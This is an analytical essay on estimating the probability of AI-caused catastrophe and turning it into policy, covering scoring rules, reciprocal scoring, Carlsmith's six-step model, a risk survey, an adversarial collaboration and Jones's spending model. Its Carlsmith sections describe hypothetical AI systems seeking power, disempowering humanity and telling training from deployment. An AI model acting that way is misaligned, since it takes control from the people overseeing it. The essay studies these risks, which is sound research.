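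Two rules are commonly used to score probability forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher scores are better. Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

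In the thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never reports less than 1 percent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Each answers a different set of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that for F to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better, each must make on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score.

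The numbers are so large because G makes a mistake on only one question in a hundred, and the mistake is tiny on either scale. If the average difference in score per question is d and the score on a single question has a standard deviation of s, the number of questions each forecaster needs is about

2 × (1.645 × s / d)²

With natural logarithms, s is 0.5 and d is 0.000025, which gives about 2 billion. For the Brier score, s is about 0.2 and d is about 0.00000033, which gives about 2 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor left out constant factors in their derivation, so their first figure is about twenty times too low. Correcting it strengthens their point.

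However, the result depends on giving F and G different questions. Most of the variation in their scores then comes from luck, because one of them may get more events that are hard to predict. When both answer the same questions, this luck cancels out, because they give identical forecasts on 99 percent of them. The number of questions needed to tell F and G apart then falls to roughly 100,000. If a tournament asks only about events with a probability below 1 percent, every question helps to distinguish them, and about 1,000 are enough.

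| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for F and G, true probabilities from 0 to 100 percent | 2 billion each | 2 trillion each |
| Same questions for both, true probabilities from 0 to 100 percent | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions for both, true probabilities from 0 to 1 percent | 1,100 | 800 |

These figures assume that total scores follow a normal distribution, which is a little optimistic for the last two rows. Only about five of the 1,100 rare events in the last row would happen. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 1,400 questions for that row and 140,000 for the row above, which is a lot for one person but far fewer than a billion.

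A simpler test compares a forecaster's probabilities with what happened, without using a rival forecaster. Suppose she gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If her forecasts were calibrated, the probability of this would be 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent, so the result is evidence against them. For forecasts of 0.3 percent, Jones's benchmark, equally strong evidence would require about 1,000 events, none of which happened. The test detects large overestimates better than small ones. If the true probabilities of the 300 events average 0.5 percent, at least one will probably happen and the forecaster will pass, but if they are closer to one in a million, almost certainly none will happen and she will fail.

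Narayanan and Kapoor are too pessimistic when they say that systematic overestimation of rare events can't be detected empirically. Organisers could ask superforecasters and AI experts several hundred questions about unlikely events that will be settled within a year, such as coups in particular countries or very large earthquakes in particular regions. The results would show whether either group tends to give a probability of one in 100 to events whose real probability is one in 10,000. The tournament's 38 resolved questions are far too few to show this. Karger concedes that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, and that the tournament's estimates could be too high or too low.

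Still, a forecaster who is well calibrated on coups may not be well calibrated on AI. Testing her on AI would take hundreds of independent questions about unlikely AI disasters, but most of these disasters depend on the same few uncertainties, including how fast the technology advances. If none of 300 related disasters happens, that may be little more evidence of her calibration than the outcome of a single forecast.

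If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, and survival is very weak evidence about which forecasts were better. If one person gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 0.1 percent, both expect humanity to survive. An observer who initially trusted both equally would favour the second by only 53 to 47 after ten years without extinction. Forecasts of smaller AI disasters, such as the event with at least 50 deaths in the panel's ninth wave, are easier to score, but they mostly test views about accidents and misuse that societies would survive.

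Scoring rules may also encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone who is very unsure of a risk should therefore report the higher end of her range. More precisely, they say in a footnote, the rule rewards reporting the mean, whereas the median may be closer to what we would call her true belief. If she finds 0.001, 0.01 and 1 percent equally plausible, for instance, the median is 0.01 percent but the mean is 0.34 percent. Their warning is fair for readers who take such a number as a typical guess, but the mean is the right input for a cost-benefit analysis because expected deaths depend on it.

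### Reciprocal scoring

For its questions about 2050 and 2100, the tournament used reciprocal scoring rather than either of these rules. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in a preprint, *Reciprocal Scoring*. In their version, forecasters with good track records form separate groups, and each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median.

Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other doesn't obviously reward the truth. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changes their answer loses the prize. But if one forecaster is known to work hard whatever the others do,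 and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer, the others have to work hard too in order to win.

In their formal model, a forecaster cares both about being right and about matching the others. If α is the weight she places on the truth and π the size of the prize, her best forecast is

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

In the model, everyone's information is imprecise but right on average, so a forecaster's best guess about the others is the same as her best guess about the truth, and she reports it. But if everyone's information is wrong in the same direction, both guesses shift together and she loses nothing by repeating the shared error. A larger prize would only make the group agree more closely on the wrong number. This is a serious limitation for AI risk, where the main worry is that a whole community may be too alarmed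 or too complacent.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 online participants, who made forecasts for 30 June on ten subjects, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned participants to three groups: one could win prizes for accuracy, another could win prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the first two groups were practically equal (median errors of −0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better) and clearly beat the third (−0.34). On a second measure, which also used the ends of each person's forecast range, the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

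This is good evidence that the method can replace ordinary scoring on short-term questions where people can find useful data, but nobody can run the same experiment on questions about extinction.

A second study is closer to how forecasts would be used in cost-benefit analysis. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Some of their expectations, such as a small benefit from banning gatherings of more than 50 people, also fit later research. But both teams thought a three-week stay-at-home order would be the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

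The teams also forecast total deaths, which can be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the reported number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but by late September the country had already reported nearly 317,000, almost three times as many. The forecasters made these errors despite having good track records, several months of data and a financial reason to predict the other team's answer. The teams' similar rankings therefore did not guarantee accuracy.

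Forecasters may also report what they expect others to think even when they disagree. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 who replied admitted that they had sometimes done this, though they changed their forecasts by only 15 percent on average. Someone with private information faces the same temptation, because the information won't help her if the other team doesn't have it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. They also suggest keeping team membership anonymous so that friends on opposite teams can't coordinate their answers.

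Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the method can work for AI risk, even with honest participants, because extra effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth when there is so little evidence. They add that future participants can look up the tournament's published medians and stay close to them. Estimates might then converge over the years even if no one has learned more about the risk.

It is also unclear whether people who predict their peers well have better judgement about the subject itself. The tournament's best peer predictors gave lower estimates of AI risk. But *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey on computers that might have subjective experiences, found almost no relation between respondents' skill at predicting their peers and their own views. None of the correlations was significant after correction for the large number of comparisons. The survey measured this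 skill with only two questions, so it could easily have missed a modest relation.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) make a more modest case for the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They argue that even if it improves forecasts only slightly, and only one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be enormous. For Jones's claim, such an improvement would help much less with the years from 2031 to 2035 than with the period up to about 2030, when most forecasters expect little risk.

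## The argument against using these probabilities in policy, and the replies

If track records can't show whose estimates of AI risk to trust, perhaps governments shouldn't use any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for this in their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, which also contains the thought experiment about scoring rules. They don't object to researchers forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using such forecasts privately, but they do object to governments basing public policy on them. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

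1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, especially if the costs are high and fall on some people more than others.
2. If the justification is a probability, it has to rest on records of similar events, on a reliable theory or on somebody's judgement.
3. No past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough for its frequency to be informative.
4. No theory describes AI progress and its governance well enough to yield a probability.
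5. The published probabilities are therefore guesses. They differ by orders of magnitude, and several pressures push them upwards.
6. So governments can't use them to justify costly rules.

The first premise, from political philosophy, is that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a core principle of liberal democracy. Their example is a ban on open AI models, which anyone can download and run. Companies and researchers who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative danger, and a median survey estimate of 5 percent is a weak justification for that.

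### What a grounded estimate looks like

Most risk estimates rely on a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one in question. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of other drivers, for instance those in the same city. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. For AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

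They contrast this with asteroids. Nobody has seen an impact cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can still estimate the chance of one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they know how quickly impacts become rarer as the energy increases, and they can extend this relationship to larger, unobserved impacts. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions from physics then give the energy at which dust would darken the sky long enough for agriculture to collapse. Someone who doubts the result can check the count of impacts, the extrapolation or the dust model separately.

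Forecasts of AI have nothing comparable. Some forecasters use the number of computations a human brain performs to estimate when AI will match humans, but even a correct date wouldn't show whether people could control such a system. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The lowest quarter of superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to read off the chart. The participants gave these estimates after spending months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor found no quantitative models in their written reasons, only the sort of speculation anyone might engage in.

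A reader commenting on the essay adds another difference between asteroids and AI that matters for cost-benefit analysis. Asteroids arrive whatever people do, so the risk without any defence is well defined, and a government can compare it with the risk after building one. AI risk exists only because of human activity, so defining the risk without safety work means imagining companies that make AI more capable while doing nothing for safety. But companies already work on making their products reliable and controllable, because customers want that. Jones's model starts from the risk without any spending on safety, which is hard to define.

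The argument that these estimates are too high is less convincing than the argument that they are guesswork. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community, and that forecasting as a hobby attracts people who worry about existential risk. These pressures are plausible, and surveys also have selection problems. But if forecasting strongly attracted worried people, it would be odd that the superforecasters gave such low figures. On the tournament questions about AI progress that have since resolved, both the experts and the superforecasters erred in the other direction and underestimated progress. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss why estimates might be too low, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof.

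### Probabilities for events without precedent

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) replied to the essay within weeks. Hickman worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus and had previously worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, so she had a professional interest in the debate. She argues that governments already have to think about dangers with no clear reference class, such as nuclear escalation. She cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compares forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting the 2024 US presidential election using only the results before 1804. Acton still considers the attempt worthwhile because it forces people to ask what would make escalation more likely, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea.

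Her most concrete example is the invasion of Ukraine. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34 percent four days later and 45 percent in late January. It jumped to 70 percent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This supports forecasting, but it's a single case that Hickman picked after the event, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics. Countries have invaded their neighbours many times, and this question was settled within weeks. The nuclear example is closer to AI, but it shows only that people make such estimates, not that the estimates are accurate.

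Hickman's case against using words instead of numbers is more persuasive. The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they associated with various phrases, and their answers differed widely. When Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "negligible", readers can't tell whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that numbers are no clearer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call techno-optimistic. That puts their own limit at around 0.015 percent, and it would have been hard to explain their disagreement with Khan without a number.

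Numbers also let us check whether a person's beliefs are consistent, even if nobody can check them against the world. Hickman imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million. This person sees a 1 percent chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. Hickman means this as an example of reasonable updating, but the estimates are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of ending up at one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the overall risk, ten times the person's initial estimate. Either that estimate is too low or the reaction to the cyberattack is too strong. The person would not have noticed this inconsistency if they had only called the risk "negligible".

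None of this supplies the missing evidence, because consistent beliefs can all be wrong and stating a guess precisely does not give it more support. Hickman shows that probabilities are useful for thinking and arguing about unprecedented events, but not that a government may restrict people because of those probabilities.

### Uncertainty in both directions

Aryeh Englander raises a more serious difficulty in a comment under the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor end by advising governments not to restrict AI development, because they say such policies are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Englander accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but asks how anyone can then be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. Evidence too weak to support an estimate of 10 percent is also too weak to support one of nearly zero. He says he doesn't know whether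 restricting AI is right, only that the essay's argument doesn't settle the question.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 percent chance of artificial superintelligence within five years. A 1 percent chance would produce Jones's 0.3 percent only if superintelligence had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone once it arrived. But a sceptic can question the 1 percent minimum, because someone who holds that nobody can estimate such probabilities has no grounds for ruling out 0.01 percent or 50 percent. Englander's version is easier to defend because it needs no minimum.

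A government that refuses to put a number on the risk still has to set a budget. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that when people try to influence the future, their actions often express "bets" about it even if they make no explicit forecast. Suppose the US government values a life at 10 million dollars and declines to spend 100 billion dollars a year on AI safety, the sum Jones calls straightforward to justify. It is then acting as if that money would prevent fewer than 10,000 expected American deaths, or lower each person's risk by less than about 0.003 percentage points.

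This limits how much the spending would reduce the risk, and it is little evidence of how large the risk is. The government might think AI is very dangerous but not know what to spend the money on. It might also reject expected deaths as a basis for the decision. Even so, spending nothing is a budget decision too, and taxpayers who might die in a catastrophe can ask the government to justify it, just as developers can ask it to justify a ban.

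### Splitting the risk into steps

If no theory gives the probability of an AI catastrophe directly, one could divide the path to it into steps and estimate each separately. The best-known attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, which covers only the danger that AI systems might seek power in pursuit of their own objectives and take control from humans by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that plan with a realistic understanding of what gaining power would achieve. He estimates the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened.

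| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40 percent | 20.8 percent |
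| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than 1 trillion dollars of damage in total | 65 percent | 13.5 percent |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. Faster AI progress alone can't explain the change. Even if the AI systems he considers were certain to become possible, his other five probabilities would multiply to only 7.9 percent, so he must also have become more pessimistic about a later step or about dangers that the six steps leave out.

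The 7.9 percent also gives a rough test of Jones's claim. For the risk over a decade to reach 0.3 percent, the chance that such systems become possible in that decade needs to be only 3.8 percent, if the rest of the sequence follows within the same ten years. That is a big assumption, because a shorter period leaves less time for things to go wrong. Like the survey answers, the 7.9 percent also includes outcomes that people might survive, but it leaves out people who use AI to do harm, whom Jones counts.

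Multiplying steps has several known problems, and Carlsmith discusses most of them himself.

Errors in the individual probabilities compound. If the third, fourth and fifth probabilities were each ten percentage points lower, the result would be 2.4 percent, and if they were each ten points higher, it would be 9.3 percent. Nobody can claim to know these probabilities to within ten points. When Carlsmith used low and high values for all the steps, his results ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

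The steps are also correlated, so forecasters should estimate each probability taking full account of what they would have learned from the earlier steps, which is hard to imagine. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, developers have found control difficult and governments have failed to react to warnings. Someone who estimates the fifth step with today's world in mind will probably give too low a probability.

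The number of steps also affects the estimate. Many people hesitate to call anything more than 90 percent likely. If they never do, they can't give a six-step path to catastrophe more than a 53 percent chance, or a twelve-step path more than 28 percent, however strong the evidence. Dividing survival into steps raises the estimated risk instead. A pessimist could list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, give each at most 90 percent, and arrive at a risk of at least 47 percent. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps and others phrased in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and again got about 5 percent, but he had deliberately kept the numbers consistent, so this is hardly an independent check.

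A catastrophe could also happen by a route that skips a step, for example if someone builds dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. So if his six numbers are right, their product is a lower bound for the danger he describes. He would add a percentage point or two for such routes.

The multiplication is sound, but all six inputs are judgements, so the method doesn't provide the theory that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. It does help locate disagreements. A reader who thinks safe systems will be fairly easy to build can change the third step to 10 percent, get an overall risk of 1.3 percent, and see that this step is where they disagree with Carlsmith. Some steps can also be compared with evidence long before any catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates his premises as claims that can be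 checked in this way, including the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

### Different answers from the same inputs

Bates, who has a background in health economics, asked 42 people interested in AI risk a version of Carlsmith's questions. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Respondents had to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist at some point. Multiplying their average answers gives an 18.7 percent risk that an AI nobody controls causes a catastrophe, but the headline figure in Bates's essay on the survey, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, is 1.6 percent.

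The difference comes from how the essay treats uncertainty. Bates ran 5,000 simulations instead of multiplying averages. Each simulation picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied those answers. A single low answer makes the whole product small, however high the others are, because no probability exceeds 100 percent. The risk was below 3 percent in about half of the simulations and 50 percent or more in about 5 percent of them. The 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of the results, which gives much less weight to a few high values than an ordinary mean does.

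Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. That follows from the simulation, but it doesn't make 1.6 percent the right figure for a cost-benefit analysis, which needs the ordinary mean. The simulations with a risk of at least 50 percent alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to that mean. If the answers to different questions are drawn independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so in theory the simulated mean should stay close to 18.7 percent. Bates puts it at perhaps 15 percent. The simulation shows how unevenly the risk is spread over the possibilities but hardly changes the average.

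Drawing the answers independently is also questionable because, as with the expert panel's scenarios, it makes the average too low if people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others. Bates admits the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. When the survey asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2 percent.

The essay's practical advice is more convincing than its headline claim. If the risk is either very low or very high, a plan based on the average may suit neither case, and finding out which case we are in could be very valuable. In Bates's data, the most informative question for this purpose was whether people could contain an AI that had begun to seek power. Bates also thinks most safety measures that were cost-effective before the analysis remain so after it.

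### An attempt to resolve the disagreement

The estimates may differ so much only because people haven't heard one another's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (which paid for the project) and other members of the effective altruism community. Both groups read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

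The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, so the ratio between them fell from 250 to about 170. This change overstates the effect of the discussion, since many participants said they had changed their minds for reasons other than the project's arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

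The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked these questions by how much the answers would change people's estimates for 2100, weighted by how likely each answer was. Even one of the best questions would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides, partly because they wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about progress in aligning AI with human goals, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Evidence that reassured one side might therefore not change the other's estimates.

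Much of the remaining gap concerned the more distant future. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping events, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They disagreed because the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

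According to a commenter on the project's announcement, the concerned group began the summary of its position by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If so, the group was dividing survival into steps, whereas Carlsmith's list divides catastrophe into steps, and this choice can change an estimate a lot before anyone looks at evidence. Another commenter thought that failing to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is weak, but the sceptics' arguments didn't persuade the specialists much either.

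One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Learning from people one trusts is sensible, but it makes 11 similar estimates weaker evidence than 11 estimates reached independently.

### Which uses the argument rules out

The collaboration supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the point that matters most for legitimacy. Informed people who understood the case for a high risk still rejected it, so a government can't tell the companies it restricts that any reasonable person would accept 20 percent, or tell the public that any reasonable person would accept 0.12 percent. A single figure is a poor basis for a costly prohibition, and using a survey median doesn't make it much better.

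Saying that governments should disregard the whole range is a further step. The sceptics' 0.12 percent is not negligible by the usual standards of public safety. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that probability would mean about 400,000 expected deaths over almost eight decades in a population the size of today's United States. Many of the sceptics considered their estimates worryingly high. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer, correctly, that even these estimates may be vastly too high, but they can't show that the estimates are.

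Their own proposal also relies on a range of estimates. They want governments to adopt policies that are compatible with many possible estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asks which range they mean. If every policy has to be worth its cost when the risk is close to zero, the higher estimates never affect the decision, and the government acts as if it were sure the risk was that low. Englander suggests also checking that the policies would help if the risk were high. Even then, a duty to report AI accidents might pass both checks but be far too little for a high risk.

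The stricter condition is defensible for prohibitions, because many people think the state should not interfere with others without a good reason. It is harder to defend for research spending, where the cost to each taxpayer can be small and no particular budget is the natural default. Jones mainly proposes spending, so the objection about legitimacy applies less to his proposal than to a ban on open models. The objection becomes stronger as the sums grow, and 1 percent of GDP a year is a lot to ask of people who think the danger is imaginary.

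His comparison with Covid-19 is weaker. The 0.3 percent figure for the pandemic comes from counting deaths and can be checked against the records, whereas the probabilities for AI come from people who still differed by a factor of about 170 after two months of careful discussion. Citing the two together suggests that they are equally well founded, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that they are not.

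## From a probability to a spending figure

A government that accepts some probability of an AI catastrophe still has to turn it into a budget. The comparison with the pandemic and the figure of 100,000 dollars a person are rough ways to do this. Jones also builds a formal model, which gives his estimate of at least 1 percent of GDP a year.

### The choice between consumption and safety

The model has one representative person with an income y, who divides it between consumption, c, and spending on reducing the risk from AI, x. There is a single danger of extinction, which strikes at the end of the first period or not at all. A period lasts T years. If she survives, she has the rest of her life ahead of her, which is worth V. She chooses x to maximise

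u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction, or utility, she gets from consuming c, δ(x) is the probability of extinction if she spends x, and β is a discount factor that makes the future count slightly less than the present. She can pay to make AI safer but can't slow it down.

Her best choice satisfies what economists call the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

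The left side is the satisfaction she loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in risk that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of her future life. As long as the right side is larger, she should spend more. Lashkari restates the condition in dollars. If a life is worth 10 million dollars, the last dollar a person spends on reducing risk should lower her risk of death by about one in ten million.

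Jones rearranges the condition into a product of three factors. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, then

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The first factor, η, is the mitigation elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second, δ, is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. For a rough lower bound, Jones sets η at 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending would lower a risk of 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. He sets δ at 1 percent and v at 180, which is roughly 10 million dollars divided by average yearly consumption of 56,000 dollars. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent. Jones wrote in his January 2025 draft that spending at least this much was "likely optimal", but by March he had changed this to "could be optimal".

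The product is a lower bound only if all three numbers are low, which is doubtful. Jones offers no evidence for the 0.01 beyond calling it plausible, and Lashkari puts two question marks next to it. The 1 percent is higher than many forecasters' estimates for a decade. The full calculation reduces the 180 to about 122, because of discounting and because people would have fewer years left by the time a catastrophe occurred. That lowers the product to 1.2 percent.

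In dollars, the same calculation is 0.01 × 1 percent × 10 million dollars, or 1,000 dollars per person. That is 1.8 percent of what an American consumes in one year, but it is the total for the whole period. Spread over ten years, it is 0.18 percent of annual consumption each year.

### The risk function and the baseline result

To get an exact answer, Jones has to assume how the risk responds to money. He uses the function

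δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it. Because of the exponential term, each additional dollar removes less than the one before. The rate of this decline, α, depends on ξ, the share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, φ and ξ are both one half, so spending can remove up to half a percentage point of a 1 percent risk. A year's GDP would remove half of that, and a second year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that was left.

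| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending, δ₀ | 1 percent | 0 to 2 percent |
| Share of the risk that can be removed, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk strikes, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Curvature of utility, θ | 2 | Fixed |
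| Discount factor, β | 0.99 for each year | Fixed for each year |
| Weight on future generations | None | None in the main simulations |

The curvature θ determines how much more a dollar matters as consumption falls. With θ = 2, a dollar matters four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Jones lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million, or 135 years of consumption, because a 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left if the catastrophe occurs in ten years. Discounting over those ten years reduces the value to 122 years of consumption.

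In these terms, the first-order condition, which is equation (6) in the paper, becomes

e^(αx) = α × φ × δ₀ × 122 × (1 − x)²

where income is 1 and α = −T × ln(1 − ξ), or 6.93. At the baseline values, this is e^(6.93x) = 4.23 × (1 − x)². The left side rises with x and the right side falls, and they meet at x = 0.158. Jones's baseline answer is therefore 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent.

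The 15.8 percent is strictly a share of consumption, because the model treats GDP and consumption as the same thing. The average American consumes 56,000 dollars, and 15.8 percent of that is about 8,800 dollars, or roughly 10 percent of actual GDP per person. Jones reports his results as shares of GDP, and the figures below use the same convention.

### How the answer changes with the inputs

Jones varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their baseline values.

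| Change from the baseline | Spending, percent of GDP a year | Remaining risk, percent | Share of the removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 | 67 percent |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 | 0.39 | 44 percent |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 | 1.20 | 80 percent |
| Only 20 percent of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 | 33 percent |
| 80 percent of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39 | 76 percent |
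| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 | 15 percent |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 | 87 percent |
| Life worth 5 million dollars | 8.3 | 0.78 | 44 percent |
| Life worth 15 million dollars | 20.2 | 0.62 | 75 percent |
| Risk strikes after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 | 44 percent |
| Risk strikes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 | 76 percent |
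| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56 | 87 percent |

The best budget can rise or fall as spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20 percent of the removable risk, much of the money would be wasted, and the best budget is 7.2 percent of GDP. The best budget rises to 15.8 percent at 50 percent effectiveness but falls to 12.5 percent at 80 percent, because a smaller sum already removes most of the removable risk.

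Jones stresses that spending stays above 5 percent of GDP in every case, but each case changes only one input. Three of the changes are lowering the risk to 0.5 percent, assuming that only 20 percent of the risk is removable, and assuming that spending a year's GDP removes only 20 percent of the removable part. Spending remains at 5.9 percent of GDP or more if only one of these changes is made, but falls to zero if any two are combined.

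Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

WTP is the willingness to pay to eliminate all the removable risk. In the baseline, it is half of 1 percent times roughly 120 years of consumption, or 60 percent of a year's GDP. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the removable share or the effectiveness of spending were a fifth as large.

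### Ten years of spending at the price of one

Jones's baseline answer of 15.8 percent of GDP a year conflicts with this willingness to pay. If removing all of the removable risk is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP, people should pay at most 6 percent a year for ten years to do it. The baseline spending would remove only two thirds of that risk. Over the ten years, people would give up 1.58 years of GDP for safety worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP.

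The reason seems to be a mismatch of units. In a footnote on calibrating α, Jones explains that a year's GDP corresponds to x = 1/T because a period is T years long. An income of 1 therefore means ten years of GDP in the baseline. But he sets the value of life at 180, its value in single years of consumption. In units of ten years, it should be 18. As a result, the equation uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost.

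Jones's slides of August 2025 allow a check without equations. In their baseline, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Early spending is somewhat more effective than average, but not by enough to make up the difference.

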